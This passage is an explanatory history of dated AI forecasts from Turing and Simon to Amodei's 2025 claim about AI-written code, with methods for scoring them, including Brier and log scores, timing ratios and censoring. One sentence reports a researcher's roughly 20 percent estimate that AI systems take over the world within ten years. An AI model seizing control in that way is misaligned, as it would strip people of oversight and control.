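# The track record of committed technologists' AI predictions, from the 1950s to 2026

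## What counts as a dated forecast and how it is scored

In the 1950s, researchers first set out to build machines that could reason and use language. Since then, scientists, company founders, futurists and critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have named years by which machines would, or would not, match some human ability. Many of those years have passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with events. Governments, investors and AI researchers plan around these forecasts, and the people who forecast most often tend to hold a strong view of where the technology is heading. That view might help them see what is coming, or it might lead them to expect too much or too little. Finding out requires marking the predictions right or wrong, which is difficult even when a prediction is short and specific.

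On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed when AI would write 90 percent of all code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He added that AI might be writing essentially all code in twelve months. Seven months later he told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with. When pressed, he narrowed the claim, saying it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

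*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came to the opposite verdict. It estimates that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, and 90 percent on a minority of teams. If scripts that are run once and thrown away also count, the share is probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. This assessment charitably assumes that Amodei meant only his own company. The forecast looked a good deal worse for professional programming as a whole.

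A year after the talk, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the prediction, which the technology blogger behind the post had saved expecting to laugh at it. The blogger conceded that AI was probably writing 90 percent of new lines by then, perhaps more, but objected that much of this was software nobody would otherwise have written, so a 90 percent share did not mean AI had taken over 90 percent of what programmers used to do. Redwood Research had counted such extra code towards the 90 percent, as long as it was the sort of thing a human employee might have written. Amodei had not specified whose code he meant or which lines count, and a grader has to settle both before reaching a verdict.

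### Forecasts and their resolution

A dated forecast is a statement that a describable event will or will not happen by a stated time. Many predictions about AI do not meet this definition. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sorts them into timelines, conditional scenarios, plans, and claims about obstacles or about the field as a whole. "If someone builds a cheap human-level AI, mass unemployment will follow" is a prediction in this sense, but it is not a dated forecast because it gives no date after which it could be judged late.

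Resolution means deciding whether the forecast event happened, under rules fixed as far as possible in advance. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, collected old forecasts that show why the wording matters. One from 1980 was that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which a reader can check. Another, from 1964, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a program that does well on IQ tests but can do nothing else would count.

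When a forecast doesn't specify how it should be scored, the grader has to set the rules. Mullins (2018) did this in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* for 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects, all made at least ten years ahead. Her team kept a lexicon of fixed meanings for vague words, had a senior analyst check each verdict, and recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed. About 41 percent needed a moderate amount or a lot, and only 22 percent needed none.

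*Assessing Kurzweil* reproduces the written instructions that Armstrong and colleagues gave the volunteers who marked the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. Volunteers were to allow two years' grace, decide what words such as "many" or "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity. They gave a verdict of true or weakly true 42 percent of the time, whereas Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

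Writing the rules in advance makes forecasts easier to score, but some questions still can't be resolved. Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts on questions with detailed resolution criteria, has annulled about 8 percent of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The estimated annulment rate for questions written by their own software was 4 percent. In the sample of 100 that an expert checked by hand, one question failed because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection it depended on.

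Once a forecast has resolved, we can say that the forecaster over-forecast if they expected more progress than occurred, or expected it sooner, and under-forecast if they expected less, or expected it later. On Redwood's reading, Amodei over-forecast, and a critic who had predicted that AI would take five years to reach the same share would have under-forecast.

### Scores for probabilities

Some forecasters attach a probability to each statement, which lets a grader check their calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The meteorologist Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early check of this kind. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only half the time when the stated probability of rain was 80 percent or higher. Good calibration alone does not prove skill. As Muehlhauser points out, anyone can be well calibrated by giving heads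 a 50 percent chance on each toss of a fair coin.

The same paper, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced the most common measure of overall accuracy. For yes-or-no questions its usual form today is:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every score, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. Someone who had said "30 percent" every time would have scored 0.42.

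The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

log score = −(1/n) × Σ ln(q)

where q is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Zero is again perfect, but there is no upper limit. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Some authors reverse the sign so that a higher score is better.

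Both scores are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the term for a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score only by stating exactly what they believe. Many sensible-looking rules fail this condition. One is the plain distance between p and y, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists beside the other two. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she says so, but only 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen, so she does better by exaggerating. With squared distances, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70 percent and 0.30 if she claims certainty.

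An invented example shows what the two scores do and don't measure. Four people forecast two AI milestones, and each person gives both milestones the same probability. By the deadline, only one milestone has been reached.

| Forecaster | Probability given | Brier score | Log score | Average probability minus share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 0.90 | 0.41 | 1.20 | +0.40 |
| Doubter | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
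| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Zealot | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.31 | +0.49 |

The enthusiast and the doubter made opposite mistakes but have identical scores, because squaring discards the direction of an error. They differ only in the last column. The zealot's extra confidence raises the Brier score by a fifth and nearly doubles the logarithmic score, which would have been infinite if the zealot had said 100 percent.

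Graders sometimes apply these scores to people who never stated a probability. Redwood Research took Amodei's "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, and from that inferred roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six. Under the base-2 logarithmic score, which is measured in bits, a miss at 65 percent loses 1.5 bits. A rival who had said 25 percent would have lost 0.4, or 1.1 less. The post's author, who had expected the forecast to fail, claimed a gain of a little over one bit. The arithmetic is correct, but the 65 percent is Redwood's estimate, and Amodei might have given a different number. Looser wording makes such estimates less reliable, because people use "likely" and "possibly" for very different degrees of confidence.

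### Dates without probabilities

Many public statements about AI carry a date and nothing else. For these a simpler measure is available:

timing ratio = actual wait ÷ forecast wait

Both waits run from the day of the forecast. A ratio of 1 means that the forecast was exactly right, a ratio above 1 means that it was too early, and a ratio below 1 means that it was too late. Amodei's forecast wait was 4.5 months, taking the middle of his range. Redwood's grader judged that the event had not happened after 7 months. Fortune (2026) reported that by late January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, was putting the AI share of code across the company at "pretty much 100%". If he and Redwood meant the same kind of code, the event came between 7 and 10.5 months after the forecast, and the ratio is between 1.6 and 2.3. That looks like a bad miss because the forecast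 wait was so short, but the forecast was at most half a year early.

Mullins measured errors in years, with a plus sign when the event came later than predicted. This is easier to picture but doesn't account for the length of the forecast. Being five years late is a much smaller error on a fifty-year forecast than on a five-year one. Her test for success does account for length, because the event had to come within 30 percent of the forecast wait. A 1990 forecast for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003, which is a timing ratio of 0.7 to 1.3.

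An unfulfilled forecast gives only a lower bound on the ratio of actual to predicted time. If someone predicted in 2006 that a technology would arrive in ten years, and it still has not arrived at the end of 2026, the ratio is at least 2 and will keep rising until it does. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, because they know only that the true value is higher than the current one. Mullins counted unrealised forecasts as failures, which is fair but does not show how far off they were.

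Leaving out forecasts that haven't resolved yet does more damage. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulates 10,000 products that break down after six months on average, and several forecasters who predict when each will fail. One forecaster uses all the available information correctly, while another has the same information but consistently expects breakdowns too soon. At four months, when only 21 percent of the products had failed, scoring just those products gave the too-early forecaster the better score, 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). Over the full set, the accurate forecaster did better, with 0.495 against 0.576. A list of AI predictions that came true will likewise favor people who habitually predict that things will happen soon.

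Taggart and colleagues address this by scoring every forecast up to the grading date and treating "not yet" as a result. They also prove that medians can be scored soundly on such data, but not averages. Similarly, timing ratios of 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, more than 2 and more than 3 have a median of 1.5 whatever the last two turn out to be, but their average depends on those two final values, which are still unknown.

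Timing ratios are less informative about people who expect something not to happen than about people who expect it to happen. If a critic says that something will not happen within ten years and it happens after four, the ratio is at most 0.4. If it does not happen in those ten years, the critic was right and there is no ratio to report.

### Worldview commitment and the four groups

A worldview commitment is a general view of how AI will develop that a person has stated publicly before making a forecast and that leads to many of their forecasts. Most well-known forecasters with such a view belong to at least one of four groups.

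Some futurists expect technological progress to accelerate exponentially. Kurzweil, with his "law of accelerating returns", is the best known. A newer group expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, within years or a couple of decades. Many of its members think the technology is dangerous. Heads of AI companies and leading researchers are grouped by their position, though they usually have a declared view as well. Sceptics hold that current methods will fall short or that progress will be much slower than its promoters say. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy in 1965, was an early sceptic.

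One person can belong to several groups. In the same talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. He also said that such systems could threaten all of humanity. He is therefore a company head who also expects transformative AI soon and fears it. People in the same group can also disagree. Redwood's grader, who is not a sceptic, sees about a 20 percent chance that AI systems take over the world within ten years, but puts the median date for full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company around the start of 2032. At the time, Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027.

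Financial interest, expertise and fame often accompany commitment but are distinct from it. Redwood Research notes that Amodei has an incentive to suggest that AI is progressing fast, whatever he believes. Armstrong and colleagues count Kurzweil as an expert on computing but not on evolutionary biology, which he also uses his law to explain. They found nothing in Dreyfus's background to suggest familiarity with AI, but still judged much of his 1965 critique to be right. To avoid being swayed by fame, they suggest imagining that somebody else wrote the prediction. If company heads turn out to over-forecast, a tally of their errors will not show whether the cause was belief or money.

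### What a clean test would need

A clean test of whether commitment goes with error in one direction would meet four conditions. One is that the commitment is on record before the outcome, because people unconsciously revise their memories of what they predicted. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues read his 1965 paper as strongly suggesting a limit to progress, and they judge him by the paper. The roboticist Rodney Brooks guards against such revision in *Predictions Scorecard* by leaving his original dated forecasts unedited, typos included, and adding dated comments beside them. He hopes to do so every year for 32 years.

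The sample must also be complete. Muehlhauser found that most arguments over whether long-range forecasting works are anecdotal, with one side listing forecasts that look prescient in hindsight and the other listing failures. Even if every item on such a list is accurate, any success rate calculated from it is meaningless because the predictions were chosen for having succeeded or failed.

Forecasters must also answer the same questions. Otherwise, a futurist who forecasts chip prices and a sceptic who forecasts driverless taxis may score differently only because one subject is easier to predict. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues propose "adversarial collaborations", in which rival schools of thought agree on divisive questions beforehand and stake their reputations on the answers.

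Finally, the scoring must show whether forecasters expected too much or too little. Brier scores alone could show that committed forecasters were less accurate than others, but not the direction of their errors. The timing ratio shows the direction, as does the gap between the average probability forecasters gave and the share of events that happened.

Even a test that met all four conditions would not establish what caused a difference in accuracy, because researchers cannot randomly assign people a worldview. Muehlhauser observes that without a randomised trial or an equally strong design, it is hard to tell which factors made one set of forecasters more accurate than another.

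## Forecasts by the founders of AI and their first critics, 1950 to 1990

Nearly all the deadlines set in the earliest AI forecasts have passed. Writers have quoted these forecasts for decades, often shortened or without their context. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, and often found that later accounts differed from the originals, which can change whether a forecast is judged right or wrong.

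### Passing for human

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, made the first well-known forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the place of one of them. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that the average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of guessing right after five minutes.

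No program managed this by 2000. In June 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London, which is enough on a literal reading. But it posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to forgive its odd answers. A clearer pass came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges talk for five minutes to a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a persona. The wait was therefore 64 or 75 years, depending on which result counts, instead of the predicted 50, a timing ratio of 1.3 or 1.5.

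Turing also guessed that a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would be enough to pass his test. Ordinary home computers had that much by 2000, in time for his forecast, but the language models that pass today take up thousands of times more. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This is harder to judge, because he gave no way of measuring educated opinion and people still argue over whether the word applies to machines. Turing called these beliefs conjectures, and thought them worth publishing because they might suggest useful research.

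### Chess and mathematics

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, and Allen Newell, a computer scientist, wrote some of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic. On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four forecasts for the next ten years. The best known is that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", provided that the rules let it compete.

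Chess mattered to these researchers because they believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. Their programs were far from playing great chess. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Newell and Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. MacHack VI, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later entered a human tournament and finished with one draw and four losses, according to *MacHack Attack*, a history on chess.com. In 1968 the strongest programs still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, part of an online collection of dated AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

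The forecast was for 10 years, but the actual wait was 39 years from publication in 1958, a ratio of 3.9. Counting from the speech raises the ratio to about 4. Kasparov did not put his title at stake in the match, but the forecast's proviso about the rules covers that objection.

Simon and Newell also expected a computer to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" by the same deadline. For a while some observers thought this was close. A program had proved one of the most elementary theorems in Euclid, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, using a proof that Pappus had published around the year 300. Dreyfus quotes the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who was delighted by the proof and believed the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the program, said in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove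 interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

A reasonable date for success is October 1996, when a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. That gives a ratio of 3.8. But people had posed the conjecture, and if "discover" means that the program must also come up with the statement, the wait lasted into the 2020s and the ratio is above 6.

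The remaining two forecasts concern music that critics would find aesthetically valuable and the form that most theories in psychology would take. Simon and Newell did not say which critics, or how to count theories, so a grader could defend almost any verdict. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), the philosopher Rapaport asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction, which by then had come true, thirty years late. Simon replied that he regarded all four forecasts as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons.

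### Machines as capable as people

Other forecasts from the period concern human-level AI, and grading them requires knowing whether it has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines human-level AI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. The paper reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put the arrival of such systems in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047 for a more demanding version. The founders' forecasts of human-level AI are therefore still unfulfilled, and their timing ratios are only lower bounds.

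In 1960 Simon wrote of machines capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers cite a 1965 reprint of the passage and so wrongly put the deadline at 1985 instead of 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep such jobs even if machines were better at everything, as long as the machines' lead was smallest there. Simon's remark about these jobs concerned who would do the work in 1980, and it didn't limit his claim that machines would be able to do any work a man can.

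I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, made at least four dated forecasts and was unusual in stating odds and ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between 1972 and 1989. That estimate assumed it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, at a cost of around half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", would exist before the century ended. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years, so his widest range ended in 2004.

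Marvin Minsky, who co-founded AI research at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, but the forecast is hard to judge because he said only "may". In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Another researcher who had spent time with Darrach complained of imaginary quotations and of demonstrations that never took place. Muehlhauser also found that Darrach called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that the robot in his story could travel about the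 moon for months on its own, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Taken at face value, the forecast would have a timing ratio of at least 10, by far the worst of any founder's, so including it in a collection of forecasts makes the founders look less accurate.

Minsky later said that he and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had agreed that it would take between four and four hundred years, a range so wide that the forecast could hardly be wrong. Muehlhauser found no source for a range like this before 1977, but McCarthy had written by April 1972 that it might take five years or five hundred.

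In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need to perform about ten trillion operations a second to match a human brain. He projected the growth of computer power forward and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. Virginia Tech assembled a machine that fast from Apple computers in 2003 for about $5 million, but this did not produce human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues observe that most forecasts of this type assume that once computers are fast enough, people will be able to build AI through hard work, without needing new insights.

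| Forecast | Date set | Outcome by the end of 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950), machine fools 30 percent of judges | about 2000 | 2014 or 2025 | 1.3 or 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell (1958), chess champion | 1968 | 1997 | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell (1958), important new theorem | 1968 | 1996, on a lenient reading | 3.8 |
| Simon (1960), any work a man can do | 1980 | not yet | at least 3.3 |
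| Good (1962), machines take over the hardest science | 1978 | not yet | at least 4.0 |
| Good (1965), ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | not yet | at least 1.7 |
| Minsky (1967), AI "substantially solved" | about 1992, at 25 years to a generation | not yet | at least 2.4 |
| Good (1970), ultraintelligent machine | about 1994 | not yet | at least 2.3 |
| Moravec (1988), computing power of a brain | 2010 | 2003 | 0.7 |
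| Moravec (1988), if read as human-level AI | 2010 | not yet | at least 1.7 |

Only the hardware forecast came true ahead of time. Good's 1965 forecast has a low minimum because he allowed 35 years, so the lower figures near the bottom of the table do not show that forecasters were improving.

### Dreyfus and the other early critics

Hubert Dreyfus began his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, by quoting Simon's forecasts. He found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case met with early, dramatic success and then unexpected difficulty. He noted that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. In 1966 an official committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation.

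Dreyfus's explanation was that people handle information in ways that the programs of the day could not. In one of his examples, a person betting on horses usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally something else decides the race, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner. People keep such possibilities at the edge of awareness and notice when one matters. A program that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that ignored these possibilities would sometimes lose to a sensible person. Armstrong and colleagues credit Dreyfus with being right for the right reasons. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors but changed his mind after reading Dreyfus's paper.

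Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas according to what digital computers could do. He considered rote association and simple formal systems, such as draughts, within reach. He expected only slight progress on complex formal systems, including chess, go and hard theorems. He called everyday activities without fixed rules "totally intractable", and among these he listed riddles, translating natural language and recognising distorted patterns. He concluded that "the boundary is near".

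Later systems have crossed that boundary in every area. Go followed chess in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Dreyfus's most striking example of what could not be programmed was the use of language. In 2026 RAND, which had published his paper, released a report that language models had mostly drafted. Sarma and colleagues directed the models, checked the facts and revised the text.

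In Dreyfus's defense, Muehlhauser argues that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one that ran the explicit, rule-based programs of the 1960s. The paper offers some support for this. Dreyfus praised a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer in which no single component does a simple, describable job. He also said that people usually learn informal skills from examples and then use them without rules. Both remarks fit today's neural networks fairly well. But Dreyfus also wrote that machines with such abilities "could not be digital computers". Taken literally, that would have ruled out the neural networks that later succeeded, because they run on digital computers.

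Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, saw this weakness early. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated the claim that AI had stagnated from the claims that a limit exists somewhere and that it lies just ahead. He asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do, even if present machines were failing because they were too weak. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. A historian quoted by Muehlhauser wrote that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years before.

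Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 a group that Papert organised invited him to play MacHack VI, and he lost. *MacHack Attack* gives the program's provisional rating after its tournament as 1239, the level of a weak club player, so the game embarrassed Dreyfus but did not bring Simon's forecast much closer to coming true.

In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that human behaviour is orderly without being completely governed by rules, and that a programmer could not reproduce it by giving a machine a list of goals. He was more careful in a later essay, *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*, where he conceded that computers that speak our language are "not in principle impossible" but doubted that the techniques of the time would ever produce them. The systems that learned to converse did use different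 techniques.

James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, kept closer to the evidence in a 1973 review commissioned by his government. He concluded, as quoted in a letter in The New York Review of Books, that 25 years of work was somewhat encouraging for specialised programs but "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones, which seemed "as remote as ever". He blamed many of the failures on the combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply as a problem gains variables. Lighthill gave no date, so a timing ratio can't be calculated, but his description of AI in 1973 has held up well. British support for AI research soon ended at all but two universities.

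In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue refuted this in 1997, when it beat Kasparov despite being able to do nothing but play chess. Like the optimists of the 1950s, Hofstadter had assumed that chess at the highest level requires whatever makes people intelligent. They concluded from this that general intelligence would come soon, while he concluded that programs would not play champion-level chess until they had general intelligence.

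### How optimistic the field was

Muehlhauser dates the peak of enthusiasm to 1956–1973. He thinks the optimism was real, at least among some leading researchers, but that later writers exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Older researchers warned against overselling even those, and in a 1984 panel discussion they introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. A search for predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, published between 1971 and 1992, found three, two of them by Moravec.

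Some researchers were cautious even at the height of the enthusiasm. Shannon wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider said in 1960 that the period in which people and computers would work as partners, before machines could think alone, might last 10 years or 500. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually learn to read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser guesses, with the benefit of hindsight, that he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after forty hours of study, but might have been swept along after fewer than fifteen, spent mostly with the optimists.

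Shannon had also helped to launch the field. In 1955 he, McCarthy, Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten men would work for two months on machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal wildly inaccurate because it gave the impression that such problems were within reach. The verdict would seem harsh if it applied only to the modest advance the proposal promised. They also think a fair reader in 1955 should have trusted it, because the four organisers had built computers and turned hard problems into workable models, and machines already did arithmetic that people regarded as highly skilled. No one had yet realised that everyday perception and movement would be harder to program than mathematics.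 Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by every test available then, the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than an outsider like Dreyfus, but Dreyfus proved more reliable.

The best check on all of these individuals is a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in the early 1970s. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near the field, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* dates the poll to 1972 and notes that Michie said little about the method. It is not even clear that he ran it. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, gives the answers:

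| Expected wait | Respondents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | none |

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that events had not yet contradicted almost three quarters of these answers. The 50-year deadline has since passed, so 37 of the 63 answers in the table, or 59 percent, now count as too early. The median answer was 50 years, and its timing ratio is at least 1.1. If human-level AI arrives in the mid-2030s, that ratio will be below 1.3. The famous 1960s forecasts of human-level AI already have ratios between 1.7 and 4.

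That gap is the best evidence here that the people who made striking public forecasts expected more than their colleagues did. It is weak evidence about commitment, because the poll came after most of the famous forecasts and several years of disappointment, and some respondents may have been as committed to AI as Minsky. Most early papers in the field gave no hint of how fast their authors expected progress to be. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers with modest expectations had less reason to write them down, and that later writers had less reason to quote those who did. Dreyfus is famous partly because he attacked the optimists so fiercely, and Simon partly because a computer did not win at chess by 1968, as he had forecast. Michie's published totals do not link answers to names, so nobody can tell whether the 17 people who expected human-level AI by 1992 held the strongest views about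 where the field was going.

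## Collections of public predictions and what they leave out

The famous forecasts are a poor guide to how people usually predict AI, because later writers chose which ones to remember. One way to avoid this is to collect every prediction a thorough search can find. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did this for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI, here meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's.

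### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 dated predictions. Few gave a single year, so Armstrong converted each one to a year. He replaced a range with its midpoint. If a forecaster named a year with a 50 percent chance, Armstrong used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superintelligent machine, or for one somewhat below human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged, because the list had few predictions of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

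He had to guess whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. AI Impacts, the research project that later revised the data, notes in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that these rules could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though speakers probably mean much the same thing by both.

The resulting dates often differed by fifty years, and seven were later than 2100. Human-level AI can first arrive only once, so many of these predictions must be wrong by decades. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* acknowledges this but adds that the predictions may still be informative as a group. If some people guess far too early and others far too late, the middle of the range can still be about right.

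Within this spread, Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster of predictions that placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. It included 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to everyone else (39 percent). A common explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant for anyone to refute during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer this range. It is even weaker evidence of bias, because many people may have honestly expected human-level AI in about twenty years.

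The database is much less useful for judging accuracy. Its median predicted date was 2030, so at least half of the forecasts had not come due by the end of 2026.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected public predictions that minds would be copied into computers, and compared the dates with the years in which the people who made them would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the years matched for every person, but nobody kept the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, named the pattern after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

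For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. They subtracted that year from the predicted year of human-level AI, so zero meant that AI would arrive in the year the forecaster was expected to die. If the law held, most results would be near zero, but only 12 of the 55 (22 percent) were within five years of it.

If the law held, older people would predict much shorter waits than younger people. AI Impacts also tested this on the revised data and found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). Maes may still have been right about the predictions she collected, which were about copying minds into computers. The hope of survival is supposed to drive the pattern, and copying a mind might save its owner from death, but human-level AI would not obviously do so.

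### The spreadsheet error

The paper's abstract also called expert predictions "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". The first half of that claim was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The closest label, "expert authority", described how a person had arrived at a prediction, as did other labels such as "causal model" and "philosophical argument". Exactly 62 predictions had the "expert authority" label and 33 did not, the same numbers the paper gave for experts and non-experts.

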